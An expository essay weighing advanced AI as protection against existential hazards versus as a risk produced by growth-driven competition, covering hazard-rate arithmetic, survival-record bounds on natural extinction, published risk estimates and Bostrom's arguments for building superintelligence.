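# Advanced AI as a Defence Against Existential Hazards and as a Hazard Produced by Growth

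## The dispute and the terms it uses

Writers who share the goal of human survival disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence makes it more or less likely. Some philosophers argue that humanity will need the technology as protection against pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and weapons not yet invented. Other writers, many of them economists who oppose the pursuit of growth, regard it as one of the largest dangers humanity faces and as a product of the same economic system that has damaged the climate.

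To see the disagreement, suppose a society could hold AI development at today's level. It would keep its existing AI, vaccines, telescopes and arms treaties, but it would have to meet every future pandemic, nuclear crisis and incoming asteroid without superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. If it continued development instead, it might gain that help, but it would risk the AI itself causing the disaster. Stopping would require enormous coordination, though some people already have detailed plans for limiting AI development. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scheme in which two countries trace the world's AI chips through customer records, move them into licensed data centres and send auditors to inspect each other's sites. The planners think they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

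The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known advocate of continuing to develop advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", and that stopping is not the safe option. He argues that without superintelligence, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and the risk to the whole species will continue and probably rise as other powerful technologies arrive. A superintelligence whose goals matched ours could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons.

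On the other side, Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that an economy of firms competing to grow could turn even a technically well-behaved superintelligence against people. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the argument to today's AI industry and hold that the existential risk from AI could exceed the risk from climate change. They also doubt that humanity is exposed because it lacks technology. They point out that societies already know how to stop climate change, but that vested interests and political failure prevent them from doing it.

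The two sides overlap. Bostrom is a prominent longtermist, someone who holds that future generations matter as much as the present one and that protecting their prospects is a central moral task. Many longtermists rank AI as the largest risk. The Longterm Wiki reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the risk from AI this century at about 10% and the risk from all causes at about one in six. On those figures, AI accounts for more than half of the total. O'Neill and colleagues, for their part, see enormous potential in AI but object to the conditions under which companies now build it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries* points out that a person can consistently support a pause on AI and oppose degrowth, because each proposal depends on its own premises.

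### Catastrophe, security and the arithmetic of survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which counted any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples that leave people alive: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power.

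Whether a disaster counts as existential depends more on its permanence than on the number of deaths. Bostrom's 2002 paper excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. By the same test, several of the harms that worry O'Neill and colleagues, such as mass unemployment and rising inequality, are not existential catastrophes in themselves, but they can still add to the total existential risk. Ord treats mass unemployment and great-power war as risk factors, which are conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one.

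Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low", a phrase that *What is existential security* quotes from Ord. Staying low is the harder requirement. A world that gets through this century without a nuclear war but keeps its missiles on alert does not meet it.

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk, H, is the hazard rate summed over time. H can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but the chance of surviving to a given date is e^(−H). As an illustrative case, a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand per year gives H = 0.1 after a century and a survival chance of about 90%. That chance falls to 37% after a thousand years (H = 1) and to about one in 22,000 after ten thousand years (H = 10), so even a modest yearly risk makes eventual catastrophe almost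 certain if it stays constant.

If the hazard starts at the same one in a thousand but halves every century, H never passes about 0.144, and humanity has an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. According to *What is existential security*, Ord's condition requires a yearly risk that either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend is not quite enough, because the hazard has to fall fast enough for H to stay finite. If it falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, H still grows without limit and the chance of survival still goes to zero, just more slowly. A very low and stable hazard also adds up eventually, but at one in a hundred million per year, the total risk over the first million years is only about 1%.

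### State risk and transition risk

State risk is risk that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact. If nobody can deflect an asteroid, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because the exposure is a year longer. Transition risk is a one-off risk from making a change, such as deploying the first superintelligence. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk"; "transition risk" is Ord's term.

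State risk is a reason to leave the vulnerable condition as early as possible. Transition risk does not by itself favour haste or delay, because it depends on how well prepared people are when they make the change.

The EA Forum entry notes that state risks tend to be natural and transition risks technological, but there are exceptions. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet the danger from them accumulates with each year of standoff, much as the danger from asteroids accumulates over time. Ord thinks that human-made risks have exceeded natural ones since the atomic bomb. Much of the background risk, the existential risk that remains if superintelligence is not built, is therefore human-made but still behaves as a state risk.

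In these terms, a society that stops AI development accepts the state risk for as long as the stop lasts. A society that continues development accepts a transition risk in the hope of a much lower hazard rate afterwards. A society can also wait and then proceed. Each year of waiting adds state risk but gives researchers more time to reduce the transition risk.

All of this assumes that superintelligence arrives in one identifiable step. Bostrom concedes that there may instead be a gradual series of advances and deployments, but he thinks the structure of the argument survives the simplification. A post-growth critic has some reason to be less comfortable with it, because if firms and states keep racing after the first system, each more powerful one may bring its own transition risk. A long enough series of those amounts to a state risk, the risk of living in an economy that keeps producing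 them. Similarly, Ord told Fitch that he expects new risks to arise "at an ever greater pace" because they stem from humanity's increasing power. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the danger would end once a first superintelligence was running safely.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

O'Neill and colleagues distinguish three levels of capability. Narrow AI performs a single function at human level or better, and the standard example is a chess program. General AI, or AGI, can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. Superintelligence surpasses people in virtually all domains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", so a machine that only equals a good scientist would not qualify.

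Present systems do not fit this scheme well. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, while some believe that current models are already past that level. A program that drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry hardly seems to perform a single function. On a test across ten cognitive domains, which O'Neill and colleagues also cite, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and newer models have since replaced both. A society that stopped at "today's level" would still have some fairly general systems.

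Narrow defensive AI is therefore better defined by its purpose than by its breadth. It is AI built for one protective task or domain, such as detecting pathogens or tracking asteroids. A society could decline to build superintelligence and still improve these systems, so the opening choice has more than two options. How much protection they could give is one of the main questions the dispute depends on.

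Breadth is also different from autonomy. O'Neill and colleagues would prioritise "tool AI", specialised systems that people use on particular problems, over "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf. But they also endorse a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Such a system might know a lot about many subjects and still be a tool. Someone can therefore object to autonomous agents without objecting to general intelligence.

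### Growth pressure, post-growth and the steady state

Growth pressure is the set of competitive, financial and political forces that push firms and states to keep expanding output. A company yields to this pressure when it cuts short the testing of a new model because a rival is about to release one. Pueyo explains the pressure on firms as a kind of natural selection in which firms that retain more of their earnings grow faster than the rest, so the economy fills up with growth-maximising firms whether or not anyone inside them cares about growth.

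Observers who do not subscribe to post-growth economics also see competition driving AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The rivalry between states adds to the pressure for growth, since output pays for armies and data centres, but it is also a separate concern because a government that had given up its GDP targets could still fear a rival's AI.

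Post-growth is an umbrella term for economics that rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. O'Neill and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting it: economic activity depends closely on energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries has long been slowing anyway. Degrowth, one branch of post-growth, calls for a planned reduction in rich countries' use of energy and materials. Another branch is steady-state economics. A steady-state economy keeps its population, its stock of physical goods and the flow of resources that maintains them roughly constant.

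Neither branch requires technology to stop advancing. A steady-state country could continue AI research, though a limit on energy use would also limit its data centres. Pueyo claims only that an economy with less competition "could moderate the pace" of technological change. Ending growth and stopping AI are separate policies, and an argument for one supports the other only with further premises.

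### Ever, soon, and in the present way

"Should humanity build superintelligence?" combines three questions, and much of the confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another. Even if humanity cannot stay safe forever without superintelligence, it does not follow that today's companies should build it this decade. And a reckless race today would not by itself show that nobody should ever build it.

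Whether superintelligence is *ever* needed is a question about existential security. Someone who answers yes claims that nothing else could bring the hazard rate down far enough and keep it there, but can still support a very long wait before building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it under present conditions. Yet Bostrom observes that even they seem to favour building it eventually.

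Whether superintelligence is needed *soon* depends on the annual background risk and on how quickly research lowers the risk of the transition. Suppose the background risk is one in a thousand per year, a launch today would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a successful launch would remove nearly all later risk. Waiting ten years would then reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 1%, so the delay would be worthwhile if the decade's research cut the 10% to about 9% or lower. The answer also depends on whose lives count. To someone who counts all future generations, ten years is a trivial delay. Bostrom (2026) counts only people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, or some 620 million in a decade. Superintelligence would not prevent all of these deaths, but including them makes delay much harder to justify.

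Whether the *present way* of building advanced AI is acceptable depends on who builds it, under what incentives and with what controls. O'Neill and colleagues argue most forcefully on this question. They want AI laboratories to become non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or an international institution modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, to take over the research. A longtermist who believes that humanity needs superintelligence soon could agree with both proposals. The same question covers differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of all technology together. A government could do this by funding better pathogen detection while holding back autonomous agents, without first deciding whether superintelligence should ever exist.

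## How large the non-AI hazards are

If the purpose of superintelligence is to protect humanity, its value depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. There is evidence about the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because humans have survived alongside them throughout their history. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have no comparable record, so estimates of their risk are informed guesses.

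### What the survival record rules out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate the rate, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists have yet to discover. The paper instead assumes a constant annual rate μ that covers every natural cause, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). It then considers which values of μ would make 200,000 years of survival too improbable to accept.

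If the extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten. Odds like that are not so unusual, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call a rate below one in 87,000 only "likely". They apply the same one-in-ten standard to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, and get a much tighter bound of one in 870,000 a year.

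Under the stricter one-in-a-million standard, the same two million years of the genus *Homo* give only one in 140,000. Several *Homo* species, including Neanderthals, died out during that time, so the genus's record measures the survival of a group of species. For *Homo sapiens* alone, one in 87,000 is the safer figure to quote.

One objection is that only species that have survived can study their past. If a species needs a very long time to develop fossil dating, every species that does this calculation will find a long record behind it, however dangerous its world is. To see how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to the model, "observerhood", when a species becomes able to study its own past. They count only the histories in which observerhood comes before extinction. In different versions of the model, it arrives through one chance event, through a chance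 event that becomes more likely over time, through several chance steps in sequence, or after a fixed period.

If observers arise through one chance event at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even when observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the one-in-87,000 bound loosens only to about one in 53,000, and the one-in-14,000 bound to about one in 12,000. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that become observers do so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and typically takes a million to become observers. The rare species that succeed will have taken about 1,000 years, so they will look back on about 1,000 years of survival, compared with the 200,000 that humans see.

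The argument fails if observers always take a fixed time to appear, say 200,000 years. Every observer's species would then have survived at least that long, so the record would be no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. In a world with an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, fewer than one species in 200 million would survive that long, and anyone who accepts that much luck should not dismiss a similarly small chance that observers appear early. They add that artwork and advanced tools existed in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development did not follow a fixed timetable.

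Art is very different evidence from dated fossils, so the African evidence is weak. Other species provide a better check because an ancient mammal's extinction has little effect on whether humans exist to study it. Fossil-based estimates for mammals reach 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one in 560,000 chance of extinction per species each year. This rate is slightly above the tightest human bound and well below the other two.

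Most of the known hazards are also rarer than the bounds. Supervolcanic eruptions appear to be more frequent, but they don't necessarily kill everybody. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres recur every 17,000 years, which would exceed the one-in-87,000 bound if each caused extinction. But human communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

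### Natural risk over a century and over a million years

Suppose the tightest bound, one in 870,000 a year, is the true extinction rate. The risk over a century is then 100/870,000, or about 0.01%. Over a million years it is 1 − e^(−1,000,000/870,000), or about 68%. On these numbers, humanity will probably need some protection from natural hazards eventually. But these hazards alone give no reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because spending a thousand years deciding what to build would carry an extinction risk of only about 0.1%.

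The 68% figure assumes the risk is at its upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* relays the argument that humans have spread to so many environments that only a mass extinction could wipe them out. There have been five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which makes the risk roughly one in a million per century, or 1% over a million years. So even the long-run need for protection depends on whether a species as widespread as ours can still die out in the ordinary ways, through slow changes in its surroundings or competition from other species. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) largely set natural hazards aside by counting humanity as having survived if it escapes every human-made catastrophe, even though a natural one would presumably end it much later.

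The risk could also be higher than the record suggests if modern life has made natural hazards worse. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, rejects the inference from deep history and thinks the natural risk of global catastrophe may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly concede this, since their bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear strike and retaliate. But they calculate that for natural disease to carry a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by between 14 and 870, so nearly all of that danger would be human-made.

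### Ord's estimates for the century to 2120

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger. Their rough comparison uses the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the one-in-14,000 bound.

The best-known set of estimates for all the hazards is a table in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Aird (2020) includes it, with many others, in a database of existential risk estimates. Two of the other sets cover enough hazards to compare with Ord's: the median answers from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and the estimates in a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

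| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Pamlin and Armstrong: extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | 0.01% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.01% | – | 0.00003% |
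| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | – | 0.00013% |
| Nanotechnology and other human-made risks | 2% | 5% (nanotechnology weapons only) | 0.01% (nanotechnology only) |
| Unforeseen or uncertain risks | 3.3% | – | 0.5% |

Ord's total for all natural hazards is about 0.01%, the same as the tightest survival bound for a century. The Precipice's *Errata* correct the book's frequency for the largest eruptions from one in 80,000 years to one in 800,000, but this doesn't change Ord's supervolcano estimate because his table already used the right number. For his nuclear figure, Ord multiplied two guesses, a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. His "other" human-made risks include dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, according to Aird's post *Some thoughts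 on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the main risks about four years after *The Precipice* came out. He thinks the danger from climate change has fallen. Emissions are well below the worst pathway scientists had modelled, and the UN's climate panel now puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than its earlier 1.5–4.5°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy replied that the panel also now expects severe impacts at lower temperatures, which could cancel some of the improvement.

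Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia was two years from expiry, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field. The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord also expected AI language models to increase the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen.

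### From a century to a year

Comparing Ord's figures with an annual bound, or with the loss from a year's delay, requires an annual rate. He puts the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding every non-AI catastrophe is (1 − 1/6) ÷ (1 − 1/10), or 0.926, which leaves a non-AI risk of 7.4%. A constant annual rate r that produces this risk over a hundred years satisfies e^(−100r) = 0.926, so r = −ln(0.926)/100 ≈ 0.00077, or about 0.08% a year (one in 1,300). Combining the non-AI rows of the table directly gives 8.7% for the century and 0.09% a year. The results differ because Ord's figures are rounded.

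A rate of 0.08% is about 670 times the tightest natural bound, but very little of it comes from the hazards people usually mention first. Engineered pandemics, "other" risks and unforeseen risks make up 96% of the risk in the non-AI rows. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all the natural hazards together come to only 0.32% a century, or about one in 31,000 a year. If Ord's numbers are right, the argument that superintelligence would protect us from asteroids and nuclear war therefore addresses only a small part of the risk.

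The same conversion gives a rate of about 0.17% a year for the 2008 survey, whose median estimates were 19% for extinction from all causes and 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI. Pamlin and Armstrong's non-AI figures add up to about 1% a century, or 0.01% a year. Their estimate for engineered pandemics differs from Ord's by a factor of 33,000, but their total differs from his by less than a factor of ten. The similar totals offer only limited reassurance, because nearly all of Pamlin and Armstrong's total comes from ecological catastrophe and a catch-all category of uncertain risks.

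*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes nuclear war and climate change as state risks but synthetic biology and nanotechnology as transition risks. If that is right, the annual figure of 0.08% is an average over a century in which the risk starts lower and rises as those technologies arrive, so it overstates the risk from waiting one more year today.

Ord's non-AI total could also be too low or too high as a forecast of the background risk in a world that stopped AI development. He gave an even chance that something more intelligent than humanity would exist within the century, so his estimates for the other hazards allow for such a system changing them. It might suppress engineered pandemics or make them easier to cause.

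### Why the estimates differ so much

Ord asks readers to take his figures as orders of magnitude and says that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If all the non-AI figures were off by that much in the same direction, the annual rate would be between 0.03% and 0.2%. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even that range surprisingly narrow, and the wider literature supports him. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, challenges Ord's treatment of AI and pandemics. He puts the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over the century, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same hazard, though he asks readers not to take his number very seriously.

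Estimates also differ widely among people who share an outlook. The philosopher William MacAskill, a longtermist like Ord, put existential risk in the twenty-first century at 1%, including the risk from AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest.

Nuclear war illustrates why the estimates vary. An estimate requires both the chance of a war and the chance that the war would be terminal, and there is a little historical evidence on the first and none on the second. David Denkenberger, who studies food supply after global disasters, took the yearly chance of war from a published study and asked 31 researchers how much a war would damage humanity's long-term future. Seven replied, including himself. His model gave a loss of about 0.29% of that future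 for each year of exposure. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century is about 0.001% a year, nearly 300 times lower than Denkenberger's.

titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* argues that data exist for ordinary disasters but are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters. A record of epidemics that killed thousands or millions of people is little help in estimating the risk of one that could kill everybody. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and considers forecasts of extinction from AI useless to governments. Part of that criticism applies to engineered pandemics, where the feared event also depends on technology that does not exist yet.

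Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the estimates that usually support the longtermist case "pessimistically high". They may be biased upwards partly because many of the people who publish them chose the field out of worry. Also, when someone ranks many imaginable threats by very uncertain estimates, the threats at the top tend to be those whose estimates happened to be too high. Agreement among the estimators is weak evidence against such a bias because, as Aird warns, many of them had probably read one another's figures or talked at length.

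The bounds on natural risk avoid most of these problems because they are based on a past record. The evidence indicates that the risk from human-made hazards is probably higher than the natural risk, but it does not settle whether that risk is closer to 0.01% or 0.1% a year, so arguments that depend on the difference deserve suspicion.

### Extinction and recoverable collapse

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. The 2008 survey covered only extinction, while Ord's figures include every kind of existential catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. His forecast could come true without an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

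Extinction is very hard to bring about. As *Extinction of the human species* notes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of the climate after a nuclear war, estimated a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 that nobody would survive a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Ord's 2% for the end of human potential after a full-scale war is 200 to 2,000 times higher. Some of that gap exists because his figure also includes permanent collapse. But Ord later wrote that there was no solid story about how a war with current arsenals could end civilisation permanently, so much of his 2% must come from mechanisms that nobody has identified.

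The chance of recovering from a disaster can affect existential risk as much as the chance of the disaster itself. Suppose a nuclear war is ten times as likely to cause a global collapse as to cause extinction, and that humanity recovers from nine collapses in ten. Permanent collapse then adds as much existential risk as extinction does. If humanity instead recovers from 99 in 100, permanent collapse adds a tenth as much as extinction. Humanity's survival record can't show which recovery rate is more accurate, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of the past 200,000 years.

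Ord counts even a war that humanity recovers from as a risk factor. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. On his numbers, peace would improve humanity's chances of long-term survival mostly by reducing risks other than a nuclear war that directly ends humanity.

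## The argument that advanced AI is needed for lasting safety

Someone can accept Ord's figures, which imply a background risk of about 0.08% a year, and still see no need for superintelligence. Better vaccines or stronger treaties might bring the risk down instead. To conclude that humanity needs advanced AI for lasting safety, a longtermist has to defend five premises:

1. Without superintelligence, some existential risk remains every year, and it accumulates.
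2. Existing institutions and technologies cannot bring that risk close to zero.
3. A superintelligence whose goals matched ours could do so.
4. Its protection would last.
5. The risk it removed would be larger than the risk it added.

If all five premises are true, humanity's long-term prospects are better with superintelligence than without it. But the claim that superintelligence is needed requires a stronger version of premise 2, one that covers future inventions and institutions as well as existing ones, because a society without superintelligence would keep inventing other things.

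"Close to zero" is a demanding standard. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, humanity would need an average hazard rate of about one in 9.5 million a year, roughly 7,000 times lower than the rate Ord's figures imply. A world protected by superintelligence would have to meet the same standard.

### How the argument developed

Early versions of the argument were about nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, and the fear that a self-copying device would destroy the biosphere. In 2002, Bostrom proposed getting superintelligence early because it "would help diminish other risks". It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that the world would spend less time with dangerous devices and no defence against them. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

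In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom turned this into an argument about the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence comes first, it may prevent a nanotechnology disaster, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

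Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 10% risk, and that a successful superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 5% plus 95% of 10%, or 14.5%. Developing superintelligence first therefore lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points. But if hurrying to do so raises the risk from superintelligence to 15%, the total is slightly higher than if nanotechnology had come first.

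Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reached the same preference by asking which of AI and nanotechnology would help with the other. He thought a "friendly" AI, one that reliably pursues goals that are good for people, would help with nearly any other problem. Nanotechnology would mainly supply more computing power, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. His later call for a global ban is consistent with this, because his 2008 preference was for an AI that researchers had made friendly.

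In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still preferred that superintelligence arrive before other dangerous technologies, but he was more cautious about rushing it. He pointed out in chapter 14 that the case for "sooner is better" assumes superintelligence is equally risky to build at any time, whereas safety research may lower the risk over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* calls trying to get AI first a "reordering" strategy and similarly objects that it leaves less time for safety research. It adds that governments could get the same order by slowing the other dangerous technologies. The EA Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* discusses the case for rushing that people might draw from the 2002 passage. That passage supports getting AI first, and rushing is only one way to do that.

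The same reasoning counts against some supposedly safer routes to superintelligence. One is brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of chapter 14, reports that emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous. But people might then build artificial superintelligence, a second transition with its own risk, and it is unclear whether the two together would be safer than a single transition.

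In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk but offers many more years of life if it succeeds. The comparison illustrates premises 1 and 5 well, but someone arguing for superintelligence on grounds of lasting safety can't use the paper's calculations, because they cover only people already alive. Those people would gain a great deal from a cure for ageing, but the cure would not by itself make the species safer.

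### Premises 1 and 2: whether humanity could manage without it

The background risk may rise, as Bostrom expects, but it could also fall. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline. If improvements like this came quickly enough, the cumulative risk would level off. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on how much institutions can reduce the risk.

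Bostrom gives his main reason for pessimism about institutions in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His examples include a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Such a world could not survive for long in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and at least a few people have destructive motives.

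Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a "black ball", a technology that devastates civilisation, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He does not claim to have proved this, only that nobody should be confident it is false. The remedies he discusses are much stronger global governance and extremely intrusive policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. The paper therefore supports the claim that *existing* institutions are inadequate, but the alternative it examines is mostly political. A longtermist can answer that human officials with that much power might become permanent tyrants and that an aligned AI would be a better guardian, but this answer depends on premise 4.

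Stopping invention would prevent new black balls, but also new defences. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will eventually tire and fall, and only the top is safe. He worries that technology could stagnate at a dangerous level because new ideas are getting harder to find and falling birth rates will eventually reduce the number of researchers. AI that could do research would remove the limit set by the number of human researchers.

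Imagine a society that stops inventing just after pathogen engineering has become cheap. Ten thousand people have the skill and equipment to make a virus that could end civilisation, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing one. The hazard rate is then one in a thousand per year, so the society has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. It can use its existing vaccines and air filters but will never develop better ones.

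This society has clearly stopped at a bad moment, but an invention other than superintelligence could protect it. If it had developed a detection and air-filtration system that stopped 99 outbreaks in 100, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 99%. It could also license DNA-synthesis machines, which would require a law and inspectors. A longtermist would reply that dangerous skills spread. If a million people eventually had the same ability, the hazard would return to one in a thousand a year even with the filters.

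The historical record is better than the urn analogy might suggest. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. By the early 2010s, NASA had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2022 its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit. In 2002, Bostrom listed asteroid mapping among the cheap ways to counter lesser risks.

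The asteroid result is the most durable of these because cataloguing asteroids doesn't change their orbits. The eradication of smallpox is less secure because two laboratories still hold the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from purchased DNA. The remaining nuclear warheads are enough for a full-scale war, and governments can build more. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms-control agreement.

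This record supports premise 2 better for human-made hazards than for natural ones. It still covers less than a century, and a failure to bring a risk near zero in that time does not prove that people never could. Longtermists can fairly reply that a single failure might leave no chance to try again. Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals, where a ban that some people break may be good enough, with self-copying nanobots, where one breach could wipe out humanity. A treaty record that looks impressive for hazards like ozone-destroying chemicals could therefore be hopelessly inadequate for hazards like nanobots.

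Anyone defending premise 2 also has to explain why a world able to prevent superintelligence couldn't control other dangerous technologies. In 2002, Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. If that applies to AI, superintelligence is coming anyway, and it makes little difference whether humanity needs it. If governments become strong enough to prevent it, they may also be strong enough to police DNA synthesis. Longtermists can reply, as Bostrom noted at the time, that bans are harder for technologies that don't need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI needs advanced chips and enormous data centres, whereas a small laboratory can engineer a virus, so a world could succeed in banning AI and still fail to prevent an engineered plague.

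### Premise 3: ignorance and disagreement

Some hazards persist because nobody knows how to stop them, and others because the people who could stop them do not agree to. A superintelligence would help most directly with the lack of knowledge, so its value as protection depends on how much of the risk comes from that.

Suppose astronomers find a comet one kilometre wide thirty years before it is due to hit Earth, and spacecraft reach it fifteen years before impact. On a rough estimate that ignores gravity, a sideways push of about 1.4 centimetres per second at that point would shift the comet by the radius of the Earth by the time it arrived. That would take about 300 times the momentum that DART gave its asteroid. A comet ten kilometres wide would be a thousand times heavier and would almost certainly require nuclear explosives.

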